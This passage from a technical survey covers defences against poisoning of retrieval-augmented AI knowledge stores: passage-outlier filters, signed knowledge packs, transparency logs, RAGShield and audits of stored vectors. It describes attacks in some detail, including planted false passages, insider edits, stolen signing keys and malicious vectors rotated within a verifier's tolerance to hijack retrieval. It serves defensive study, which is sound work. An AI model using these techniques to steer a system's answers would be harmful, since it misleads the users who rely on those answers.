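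RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, compares passages using a separate model chosen by the defender. The model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the defence records how each passage shifts the model's internal numbers. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, leaving a residual for each passage. It then finds the geometric median of the residuals, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a minority of outliers cannot move far. The defence scores each passage by how much its residual differs in direction from this median and from its nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of the passages.

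Its theorem guarantees a context without planted passages if they are in the minority and their residuals lie far enough from the honest ones. The second condition is very demanding. Take ten passages, one of them planted, and let D be the distance between the planted residual and the average of the honest ones. Because all the residuals sum to zero, the honest average lies D/10 from the origin. The theorem requires this length to exceed k/(k − 2k′) times Δ, an upper limit on the distance between any two honest residuals:

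$$\frac{D}{10}>\frac{10}{10-2}\,\Delta\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad D>12.5\,\Delta$$

The planted passage must therefore be more than 12.5 times as far from the average of the honest passages as any two honest passages are from each other. Quan and colleagues note that not every false document will be separated as the theorem assumes.

The experimental results are much better than this condition suggests. With one PoisonedRAG text among ten passages, RAGSentinel lowered the attack's success rate from 32–61 percent to 3–11 percent across three question sets and three models. It sometimes reduced accuracy when there was no attack. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers fell from 76 to 61 percent. Once an attacker planted four of the ten passages, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

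Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the procedure but could not query the defender's separate model. These attacks were somewhat more successful, reaching 11 percent on HotpotQA. But the default model is publicly available, so an attacker who guessed that the defender used it could download it and test her texts against it. Quan and colleagues leave defending against such attackers as an open problem.

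### What attack success rates hide about defences

Studies usually judge a defence by the attack success rate that remains. Benchmarks such as RAG Security Bench, with its 13 attacks, also report totals. Dahal and Xiong instead recorded four answers to each question, from clean and poisoned search results, each with and without the defence. They kept the question, the attacker's target and the answering model the same. If P is the share of questions for which the defence removes the target from the poisoned answer, and J the share for which it adds the target to an answer that did not contain it, the net benefit is

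$$N=P-J.$$

Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B and 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages. Dahal and Xiong adapted TrustRAG and the keyword version of RobustRAG to a common program, so the results are not exact reproductions of either. They also tested telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence.

With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, 60 answers contained the attacker's target when no defense was used. TrustRAG removed the target from 20 of these answers but added it to 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Keyword voting removed it from 15 and added it to 15 others. TrustRAG would appear to stop a third of the attacks if only removals were counted, and to have no effect if only the totals were compared.

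Both readings are wrong, because an answer can mention the target in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed TrustRAG answers and confirmed 16 of the 20 removals as genuine. Of the 20 additions, 6 endorsed the false answer and 14 questioned or rejected it. They then had a language model judge whether each answer in the main tests endorsed the target. The table gives the number of answers out of 100, with one planted passage per question.

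| Defence | HotpotQA: contains target | HotpotQA: endorses target | Natural Questions: contains target | Natural Questions: endorses target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword voting | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Cautious instruction | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

On Natural Questions, keyword voting looks slightly better than TrustRAG by the number of answers that contain the target, but clearly worse by the number that endorse it. The cautious instruction made the system more vulnerable by both measures. The judge was uncertain about 9 to 13 answers in each group. In a check of 100 answers, the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69 and agreed with the human reviewers on 64 of those, though the reviewers were the researchers themselves.

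A defence can also affect answers when the store is clean. On HotpotQA with no planted passages, TrustRAG raised the number of answers containing the target from 17 to 29. Many of these may only mention the target without giving it as the answer, because TrustRAG's answers were long, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions. The length also made it hard to tell whether the answers were still useful. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct, compared with 80 for the undefended system.

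Dahal and Xiong also built 311 cases in which a planted passage was meant to work only in combination with an honest one. Without a defense, 27 answers contained the target, but only 7 of them needed both passages. Keyword voting stopped 6 of those 7, as expected of a method that separates passages. But it also added the target to 11 other answers, so the total fell only from 27 to 25. TrustRAG also stopped 6 of the 7, but raised the total to 37.

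Small errors in a test program can make a defence look much stronger than it is. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's program saved only the first line of each keyword-voting answer. With five planted passages per HotpotQA question, the program found the target in 26 of 100 answers. After they recovered the full answers, it found the target in 91.

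## What signatures and provenance records prove about stored data

A digital signature lets the tax office check whether a note on deadlines came from the finance ministry and whether anyone has changed it since the ministry signed it. Filters and votes cannot establish the note's origin because they judge a passage by its wording or by how many other passages agree with it. The signature check does not depend on the note's meaning, so a forgery fails however well it is written, but a false note with a valid signature passes.

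### Signing one tax note

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash. Suppose the ministry publishes the sentence "The deadline for online returns is 31 January 2027." If someone changes 2027 to 2028, about half of the bits in the hash change, and you cannot tell from the new hash how small the edit was. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash.

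A hash alone does not stop an insider, because a clerk who can edit the note can often replace the stored hash as well. The ministry therefore signs the hash:

$$h=H(m),\qquad \sigma=\mathrm{Sign}(sk,h),\qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk,h,\sigma)\in\{\text{valid},\text{invalid}\}$$

Here m is the note, H is the hash function, sk is a secret key that only the ministry holds, and pk is the matching public key, which anyone may have. The tax office recomputes the note's hash and uses pk to check it against the signature σ. After the clerk edits the note, its hash no longer matches the signature, and she cannot make a new valid signature without sk. If she steals sk, she can sign a note with the wrong year and it will pass the check.

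A publisher can also put many passages into a few files, list the hashes of those files in a manifest, and sign only the manifest. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested this with 950 passages on an offline Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. After they changed a passage, its file's hash no longer matched the manifest, and after they edited the manifest, the signature check failed. Checking a pack of files took about 4.4 milliseconds.

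A signature check depends on the exact characters, so correcting a spelling mistake breaks the signature just as inserting a false year does. Ingestion also cuts notes into passages, and a signature on the whole note cannot verify a single passage. Either the publisher has to hash the finished passages, or the office has to check each note before ingestion cuts it and then protect the passages with its own hashes.

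### Merkle trees and transparency logs

With a Merkle tree, the ministry can sign many notes at once and still prove that any one of them belongs to the signed set. For eight notes, a program hashes each note to get h₁ to h₈, joins these hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains:

$$h_{12}=H(h_1\|h_2),\qquad h_{1234}=H(h_{12}\|h_{34}),\qquad r=H(h_{1234}\|h_{5678})$$

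The sign ‖ means joining two values end to end. The ministry signs the root, r. To check note 1, a subscriber needs only the note, the signed root and the hashes h₂, h₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈. She hashes the note, combines the result with those three hashes in order and compares the final value with the signed root. If someone has changed the year, every hash she computes will be different, including the root. As *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (2026) points out, she does not need to see the other notes, so the set could include staff-only ones. For 10,000 notes, the proof needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which exceeds 10,000.

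A transparency log uses such a tree to keep a public list of everything a publisher has issued. According to *VCT* (2026), the operator regularly signs the current root and can produce two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, using a short list of hashes like the one above. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log begins with the older version. If the log had eight entries on Monday and ten on Friday, a subscriber who kept Monday's root can confirm that the first eight are unchanged. An operator who had rewritten the third entry could not produce this proof. *Right to History* (2026) reports that one design needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

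The operator might still show the tax office one history and other offices another, each internally consistent. The offices would discover this only by comparing the roots they received. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that detecting manipulation depends on someone preserving the roots and exporting them from the system. If the only copies are on a server that the dishonest clerk controls, she can rebuild the whole log around the false year. A log also accepts every note, true or false, and helps to establish afterwards when each appeared. An access log, which records who read or asked what, serves a different purpose.

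### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and truth

The signature check protects integrity by detecting the changed year, and authenticity by detecting a stranger's note under the ministry's name. It does not show how the ministry arrived at the date. That information belongs in a provenance record, which describes where data came from and what was done to them. Suppose an official copies the date from a forum post into a note, and the ministry signs it. The note is authentic and unchanged, but a provenance record that begins with the signature omits the forum. A complete record would list the forum, but the date could still be wrong. Likewise, an unsigned note with no provenance record could be correct.

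Signed provenance records are better developed for images, audio and video than for text. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open specification for such records. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes how a program checks that the hash in the record matches the file and that the signer's certificate leads back to a trusted authority. Taking a screenshot of the file or re-encoding it on a social network separates the content from its record.

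Text loses its provenance record even more easily, for example when someone pastes it into an email. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of forgery. If the tax office rejects all unsigned text, it loses useful forum posts and probably many of its own older notes, but accepting unsigned text lets an attacker avoid the signature check by leaving her text unsigned.

### "It is signed, so it is safe to answer from"

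This argument holds only if the signature is valid, nobody else has the key, the signer is entitled to speak on the subject, the version is current and the content is true. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested most of these conditions on knowledge packs, which are signed, versioned bundles of passages that update a store. They offered eleven packs to the Raspberry Pi and compared two verifiers. One checked only the signature and hashes, while the other, a layered verifier, also checked the status of the key, the version number, the expiry date and the embedding model.

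| Pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered verifier | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted | Nothing |
| Changed passage | Rejected | Rejected | Text altered after signing |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected | Index does not belong to the pack |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | Signer not recognised |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | Key no longer trusted |
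| Revoked key, but manifest names the current one | Accepted | Rejected | Key no longer trusted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected | Version not current |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected | Version not new |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected | Version not current |
| Built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | Incompatible with the device |
| False passages, valid signature | Accepted | Accepted | Content untrue |

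A signature made with a stolen key is as valid as one made by the owner. The ministry can revoke the key, but this protects only the offices that receive the revocation notice, and only after someone discovers the theft. Revocation also casts doubt on every note the ministry itself signed with that key, unless a log shows which ones it issued before the theft. The revocation check is also easy to get wrong. The first version of the layered verifier accepted a signature from any trusted key but checked for revocation only on the key named in the manifest, so a thief could sign with the revoked key and name the current one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review, corrected it and repeated the tests.

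The experiment did not test whether the signer has authority over the subject. For example, a certificate can link a key to the finance ministry, but it does not establish that the ministry sets local property tax rates. The office can list the subjects each key may sign for and have a program enforce that list, but people have to write it.

A statement signed by someone entitled to make it can still be used in the wrong context. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, 2026), a theoretical paper on governance, gives the example of a government procurement panel that receives an application citing a research partnership that was genuine but expired six months earlier. Similarly, the tax office's assistant could mislead a trader by citing a signed extension to 31 March that applies only to a flooded district elsewhere. Orban proposes including such limits in the signed data, so the ministry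 could add the district and the tax year, but the assistant would still have to find out where the trader lives.

Version numbers prevent a device from returning to old content. A device that holds version 12 refuses version 11, but it cannot detect that version 13 exists if an attacker withholds it. An expiry date limits how long the device will accept version 12, provided its clock is right. If the expiry period is short, however, a late update could leave a disconnected office without valid notes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis assume, without testing, that an attacker cannot reset the stored version number and that the device loads exactly the data it checked.

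To test whether signed data can be assumed true, researchers chose 30 questions that an AI system had answered correctly and wrote five passages giving a false answer to each. They added these 150 passages to the 950 existing ones and signed the combined set with the current key. The system then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. Further checks on whether the passages resembled the question and supported the answer stopped only one of the 14 planted answers, because the planted passages repeated the question and stated the false answer.

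Cryptography protects the text against later changes and ties it to a key. It can also enforce rules that people set about keys, subjects and versions, but it cannot make the content true. Signed data is therefore not always safe, but requiring signatures still excludes many attackers, such as outside contributors and cloud providers that alter stored passages, because they have no key. It does not stop attackers who hold a key, steal one or persuade its holder to sign something false.

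### How knowledge packs divide authority

If one key could sign everything, anyone who stole it could replace the ministry's whole collection. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, therefore require different signatures for different kinds of change. A content key can only add passages, while replacing or deleting one requires signatures from a minimum number of editors, such as two out of three. This scheme follows The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates safely.

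Suppose the tax office has version 41 and receives version 42, which adds a note on a new relief and replaces the one on deadlines. The device goes through the following checks:

1. It verifies the signatures and hashes, and makes sure that none of the keys has been revoked.
2. It confirms that 42 is higher than its own version number and that the pack builds on the version 41 it already has. A pack with a different history fails.
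3. It compares the actual changes with those listed in the manifest.
4. It counts the editors' signatures for the replaced note on deadlines. The new note on the relief needs only the content key.
5. It checks the pack against the transparency log.

The second study tested 19 updates on a Raspberry Pi: 12 structural attacks that broke rules of this kind, three legitimate updates, three attacks through the content, and one pack whose vectors did not match its text. The device rejected all 12 structural attacks and made the expected decision on 17 of the 19 updates. It wrongly quarantined one harmless addition and mishandled one poisoned addition that did not overlap with existing passages. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis made up the updates themselves, so the result mainly shows that the program enforces its rules in cases they thought of. They work for a company that develops software in this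 area and funded the study.

Separate keys protect best against a clerk who wants to remove or alter the true note on deadlines. They protect much less against most of the poisoning attacks described so far, which only add passages. A thief with the content key can leave the true note alone and add one claiming that the deadline has moved to 31 March. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried to catch such additions with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Their system quarantines a new passage if the estimated probability that it contradicts a nearby existing sentence is at least 0.5.

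This screening did worse than guessing at detecting additions that silently override an existing fact. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless item, was 0.18. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, so the screen usually gave the harmless item the higher score. The model scores a near-copy with one altered fact as supported by the original because almost all the words match. An altered entry such as "The deadline for online returns is 31 January 2028" may therefore look less suspicious than an honest note in fresh wording.

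Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.82 on the same cases, but the screen would then mostly detect near-copies. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tried a direct measure of near-duplicate edits, which reached 0.998. An attacker can defeat this measure by rewriting the whole sentence. The office could instead require editors to sign new notes that state dates or amounts, though this would give the editors more work.

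A pack often includes embeddings as well, so that small devices don't have to compute them. The signature then covers the vectors too, but it doesn't prove that they were computed from the text in the pack.

### Text derived from unsigned documents

A hash check also protects only the data it is applied to. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter on a store of building regulations. LightRAG builds a graph of the things and relations mentioned in its documents, and gives the model descriptions from this graph along with passages from the documents. The filter removed every passage whose document was missing from a manifest of approved hashes. No planted text reached the model as a passage, and the filter was the most effective defence in the study. All the attacks that still succeeded came through the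 graph descriptions, which LightRAG had already derived from the planted documents.

The filter blocks genuine changes that nobody has registered, but the same leak hid this drawback. When the researchers added a genuine amendment without registering it, the filter blocked its passages, yet the answers were no worse. In 14 of 16 measurable cases, the amendment's wording had reached the prompt through the graph descriptions. If the filter had covered the graph as well, the system would have missed the amendment. The tax office therefore needs to check documents before the ingestion program derives anything from them, and to register genuine changes promptly so that a hash filter does not block this year's new allowance as if it were a forgery.

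### RAGShield

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, combines signatures with checks on content, and designed the system for government services such as tax guidance. Each document arrives with a record, called an attestation:

$$\mathcal{A}(d)=\langle h,\,s,\,\tau_s,\,k,\,t,\,\sigma\rangle$$

The provenance record contains the document's hash, its source, the source's trust level, an identifier for the signing key, the time and the signature. Before hashing, the program strips invisible characters and hidden text, and blocks a document if these make up more than 20 percent of it. The signature covers the hash, the source and the time, but not the trust level. Someone could therefore raise the trust level in the record without invalidating the signature, so the system should look it up by source instead of reading it from the record.

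Laws and regulations have a trust level of 1.0, agency publications 0.8, public comments 0.3 and unsigned documents 0.1. The search multiplies similarity by trust:

$$\mathrm{score}'(q,d)=\mathrm{sim}(q,d)\cdot\tau(d)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α controls how much trust matters. With α = 1, a planted forum post with a similarity of 0.91 scores 0.91 × 0.3 = 0.27, while the office's own note at 0.86 scores 0.69. This weighting would defeat an attacker who copies the question into her text to rank first. But a statute with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.70 and ranks above the office's note, even though it may have little to do with the question. A false note from a trusted source also receives that source's full trust weight.

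Three further checks are meant to detect documents planted by insiders. One flags a new document whose similarity to an authoritative text is between 0.55 and 0.92, because a document that covers the same subject without being a copy may contradict the original. Another flags documents with too few similar neighbours to corroborate them. The last flags documents far from the average embedding of their subject. None of these checks compares facts, so an honest new note on an existing tax could easily score between 0.55 and 0.92 and be flagged too.

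Patil tested the system with 500 passages from Natural Questions, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table gives the attack success rates. Patil added the last attack separately to look for a weakness.

| Attack | Attack documents | No defence | Attestation only | Content checks only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 15 | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged signature | 10 | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
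| Insider with a valid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Signed attack adapted to the defence | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Existing document replaced in place | 20 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 17.5% |

As one would expect, attestation stopped outsiders but not insiders. The content checks alone reduced the success rate of the first five attacks to zero, so the test gives no evidence that adding attestation improves the result. Patil also reports no false alarms, but the test set as described contains established passages and attack documents and no legitimate new notes, so it doesn't show how often the checks would block a real change in the rules.

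In the final attack, an insider replaced 20 stored documents with copies in which a single number differed, such as 1789 instead of 1788. The insider checks skipped these documents because they treated them as part of the established collection. They would probably have missed the changes anyway, since the average similarity between the original and altered versions was 0.9964. An ordinary hash would have revealed every edit, and Patil recommends storing hashes and requiring a new attestation for each change. If the office compares hashes just before it builds the prompt, it can catch edits made in the index after ingestion, which a check only at ingestion would miss, and passages altered after the search, the attack studied in *In RAG We Trust?*.

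Patil also offers a mathematical bound. If a share p of the documents has valid attestations and the attacker cannot forge signatures, the success rate is supposed to satisfy

$$\mathrm{ASR}\le(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{baseline}}$$

The proof is convincing when p is 1 and the system refuses all unsigned documents, because an outsider then cannot add any. For smaller values of p, it assumes that the attack weakens in proportion to the unsigned share of the store. PoisonedRAG is a counterexample, since its attack succeeded with five poisoned texts per question in a store of 2.7 million. If 99 percent of the tax office's notes are signed but the office still accepts unsigned forum posts, one well-aimed post may be enough for an attack to succeed. Trust weighting might lower that post's ranking, but the bound does not depend on such weighting.

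*RAGShield* is a preprint by a single author, Patil, and needs independent confirmation. Patil simulated the signatures with a simpler code based on a shared secret and used simplified versions of the rival defences. In ten scenarios, Patil compared the answers a model would give with and without the planted text, but did not run an end-to-end test with a deployed language model. The insider checks also need a clean store to compare against. The attack success rate rose from zero to 5.7 percent when 5 percent of the collection was already poisoned, and to 12.9 percent when 10 percent was.

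### Signing single facts

A store that holds facts as a graph can protect each fact separately. One way is to package each fact as a nanopublication, which *Provenance-Centered Dataset of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2015) describes as three linked graphs. The assertion contains the fact, for example (online return 2025–26, has deadline, 31 January 2027). The provenance records the fact's origin, such as the regulation it was taken from. The publication information records who created the nanopublication and when.

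The package's web identifier, called a Trusty URI, contains a hash of the content. In an example from *Knowledge Graphs Evolution and Preservation* (2020), the hash is the last 43 characters of the address. Anyone who follows the link can compute the hash of the package they receive and compare it with the one in the address. If someone has changed the year to 2028, the hashes won't match. An attacker can still publish the false year as a new nanopublication, whose identifier will match its content. The identifier therefore protects a reader who got the link from a reliable source, but proving who created the package requires a signature. The identifier also doesn't show whether a newer version exists. Publishers can group nanopublications into indexes, which *Living Literature Reviews* (2021) describes as a way to reference and version whole datasets.

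Unlike plain text, the same graph can be written as many different files, which have different hashes. Reordering the statements changes the file's hash but not the graph. Programs may also give different labels to items that have no name. For example, a graph might state that a return has a penalty, and that the penalty is 100 pounds and applies from 1 February, without naming the penalty. One program may label it "b0" and another "x7". The two files describe the same graph, but a valid signature on one would fail on the other because their hashes differ.

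In 2024, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a standard called RDF Dataset Canonicalization for graphs in its Resource Description Framework (RDF) format. The procedure labels each unnamed item based on its connections to the rest of the graph, then writes all the statements in a fixed order. Every program therefore produces the same text to hash and sign. Some graphs deliberately designed to be difficult take extremely long to process, so a store that accepts graphs from outsiders needs a time limit. The standard doesn't interpret values, so "100" and "100.0" produce different hashes.

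Trusty URIs are older than this standard and use their own method to compute a hash that doesn't depend on the file format. *Trusty URIs* (2014) presents a prototype website that verifies each nanopublication before displaying it. Later uses are also in research, and include the 2015 dataset of drug interactions and the papers and reviews in *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022). The Open Research Knowledge Graph, a database of scientific findings, lets users publish individual statements as nanopublications, according to *Rosetta Statements* (2024).

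Of the techniques in this section, transparency logs have the clearest record of large-scale use. *Right to History* reports that Certificate Transparency, the public log of the certificates that identify websites, covers billions of certificates. For knowledge stores, the evidence comes from prototypes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no common standard that covers the origin, version, expiry and revocation of a store's contents together. Patil notes that most government documents have no signing system, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs those in the Federal Register.

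## Whether a stored vector matches its signed text

A valid signature on a knowledge pack does not show that the publisher computed each vector from the text beside it. Packs include precomputed vectors to save time. For example, a Raspberry Pi 5 took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages with one common model.

Reviewers read a note's text, but the search ranks notes by their vectors. Suppose the finance ministry's pack contains an accurate note that traders in a flooded district have an extension to 31 March. An attacker who controls the ministry's publishing system keeps the text but gives it a vector close to that of the general question about deadlines. Reviewers approve the note because it is true, and the search then returns it first when a trader from elsewhere asks about deadlines. A filter that examines the text finds nothing unusual, because the attacker doesn't need to add the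 general question to it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, in *Signed but Steerable*, call this the text-vector integrity gap. An ordinary vector database has the same gap if someone with write access can store any vector beside any text.

### Vectors chosen before their text

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, choose malicious vectors first and attach text to them afterwards. They place the vectors at the centres of clusters of stored vectors. These centres are almost empty, yet most stored vectors are closer to the centre than to one another. For independent vectors x_i with centre c and total variance m₁, the average squared distances are

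$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_i-c\|^2\approx m_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2=2m_1.$$

A typical passage is therefore about 1.4 times as far from another passage as from the centre. With hundreds of dimensions, distances vary little around these averages, so few passages are as close to a given passage as a vector at the centre is. The pattern is similar for users' questions.

Li and colleagues added one malicious vector for every hundred genuine ones, spread over more than 3,000 clusters. At least one malicious vector appeared in the top ten results for 90 to 94 percent of HotpotQA questions and 46 to 72 percent of MS-MARCO questions, depending on the embedding model. They call this the attack success rate, though it measures retrieval rather than wrong answers. In a complete question-answering system, the attack lowered the score for overlap with the correct HotpotQA answers from 51.8 to 37.0.

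One percent would mean 600 planted vectors among the tax office's 60,000 passages, far more than the handful that PoisonedRAG needs for one question. But the attacker doesn't have to guess any questions. She might also get the vectors in without touching the office's systems, through a public dataset shared with ready-made embeddings. Li and colleagues tested this route on their own poisoned copies of three such datasets. They note that re-embedding all the text would remove the malicious vectors, but consider this too resource-intensive to do often.

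### Why a recomputed vector differs

The office could recompute the vector of each passage and compare it with the one in the pack. If it required an exact match, it would reject many correctly computed vectors, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because the sum rounds to 100,000,000, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. An embedding model adds up many thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software and how many texts it processes at once.

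*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that three embedding models produced identical vectors when rerun with the same settings, but that changing the numerical precision always shifted the vectors slightly. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also got identical results from repeated runs, but different ones when they changed the number of texts per batch or the type of processor. Vectors from a desktop processor and a Raspberry Pi differed in angle by at most 0.04 degrees.

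The differences are much larger when a device saves time by computing with 8-bit integers. In the version tested, the rounding scale depends on the texts in the batch, so one text can change another's vector. To accept 99.9 percent of honestly computed 8-bit vectors, a verifier had to allow a cosine as low as 0.904 (an angle of 25.3 degrees) between each one and the full-precision vector for the same text.

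### The margin law

A verifier that allows for such differences accepts a vector if its cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least τ. An attacker can therefore rotate a vector by any angle up to α = arccos τ towards a question's vector, and the verifier will still accept it.

For a question q, let θ_g be the angle between the question and the correct passage, and θ_c the angle between the question and the closest other passage. The angular margin is the difference:

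$$m(q)=\theta_c-\theta_g$$

The attacker rotates the competing passage's vector towards the question by α, which reduces its angle to θ_c − α. It takes first place when this is smaller than the correct passage's angle:

$$\theta_c-\alpha<\theta_g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m(q)<\alpha$$

Suppose the vector for the note with the correct filing deadline is 40 degrees from the sole trader's question, and the vector for the note on the flooded district is 45 degrees from it. A cosine tolerance of 0.999 lets the attacker move the flood note's vector by up to 2.56 degrees. That brings it to 42.44 degrees from the question, so the correct note still ranks first. A tolerance of 0.99 allows a move of 8.11 degrees, so the flood note can reach 36.89 degrees and rank first instead.

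A publisher controls both vectors, so it could also move the correct note's vector away from the question. The attack then succeeds when the margin is below 2α. At a tolerance of 0.999, 2α is 5.13 degrees, so even the stricter check fails in this example. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis report only the case in which the attacker moves one vector.

For a set of questions Q, the share that an attacker could hijack in this way is

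$$\mathrm{HR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\left[m(q)<\arccos\tau\right].$$

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. The owner of a store can calculate the rate from honest vectors and a list of users' questions, without attacking anything, but has to know or assume which passage is correct for each question. The law matched their simulated attacks exactly, but this mainly confirms the calculation, since the simulation uses the same geometry.

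### How many questions a tolerance exposes

They applied the law to 950 passages from SQuAD 2.0, a public question set, using two embedding models, the larger BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM. The median margin was 5.2 degrees for BGE-M3 and 7.4 degrees for MiniLM. The table gives the share of questions that an attacker could hijack. The last two columns are for an attacker who knows other questions about the same passage but not the user's exact wording.

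| Cosine tolerance | Angle | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

These shares cover only questions for which the correct passage ranked first before the attack. Those made up 78 percent of the answerable questions with BGE-M3 and 70 percent with MiniLM. The angle tolerance in the last row comes from the 8-bit version of MiniLM. The BGE-M3 figures in that row show the effect of applying the same tolerance, but 8-bit BGE-M3 may need a different one.

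A question is exposed if some change to a single vector would displace the correct passage from first place. An attacker can't necessarily hijack all the exposed questions at once, because moving a vector towards one question may move it away from another. Displacement may also be harmless. Across five collections, up to 5.5 percent of questions were exposed at a tolerance of 0.04 degrees, but most of the highest rates came from exact duplicates, and without them the highest rate was 1.2 percent. If two leaflets print the same deadline, it makes no difference which one ranks first. Even when the competitor is a different text, the correct passage may still reach the model in second place.

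### Effect on answers

To measure harm, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on the Raspberry Pi and asked it 100 answerable questions. For each question, they added a note saying that the requested information was not in the collection. The note's text never changed. Its correct vector would not have placed it among the three passages the model read, but they gave it a vector as close to the question as the verifier's tolerance allowed.

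| Condition | Note reached the model | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Attack, tolerance 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Attack, tolerance 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

At a tolerance of 0.999, the attack had almost no effect, although the margin law gives an exposure of 17 to 25 percent. The law applies to an attacker who uses the closest competing passage, which needs only a small rotation, whereas this note was off-topic and needed a much larger one. A note on a related subject, such as the flooded district, could need a smaller rotation.

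The researchers also prepared a separate vector for each question, so the fall from 75 to 39 percent does not show what one tampered note would do to a whole store. Most of the damage was refusals, as in a jamming attack. The researchers assumed that reviewers had approved the note, but a careful reviewer might question why a tax collection needs a note denying that it contains the answer.

### Compressed vectors

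Large stores rarely keep full-precision vectors. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to a fixed set of levels, such as 256 for an 8-bit code. Product quantisation splits the vector into short pieces and replaces each with the index of the most similar entry in a codebook. A binary code keeps only the sign of each number. Each method saves space but changes the vector, slightly or substantially, so an audit that compares stored vectors with recomputed ones has to tolerate the difference.

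Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance just wide enough to accept every legitimate vector. They applied the margin law to five collections and both models.

| Storage | Largest honest error | Exposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit scalar | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit scalar | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 41–47° | 100% |

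The researchers then attacked a product-quantised FAISS index of 57,638 documents from a set of financial questions. For each of 60 target questions, they took an irrelevant document that ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its codes to raise its score. They then undid the least useful changes until the vector passed the audit. All 60 tampered vectors passed, and the tampered document ranked first for 25 percent of the questions.

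This is well below the 100 percent exposure that the margin law gives for the same index, but the two figures measure different things. The law assumes the closest competitor and allows any vector within the tolerated angle, while the attack started further down the ranking and could use only codebook entries. The attack also used a simple step-by-step method to select changes, so a better search might succeed more often.

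### Checking the codes instead

The verifier can avoid a wide tolerance by comparing compressed codes with compressed codes:

1. It recomputes the embedding from the text.
2. It compresses the result with the store's codebook, which it must have obtained from a trusted source.
3. It compares its codes with the stored ones. It accepts a neighbouring code only where its own value lies so close to a boundary that rounding noise could have tipped it over.
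4. It replaces the accepted codes with its own.

Suppose an 8-bit code has a rounding boundary at 0.125. The ministry's computer gets 0.1250001 and rounds up, while the tax office's gets 0.1249999 and rounds down. The third step allows this mismatch. It would not allow a different code for a value of 0.123, because the noise is too small to move that value across a boundary.

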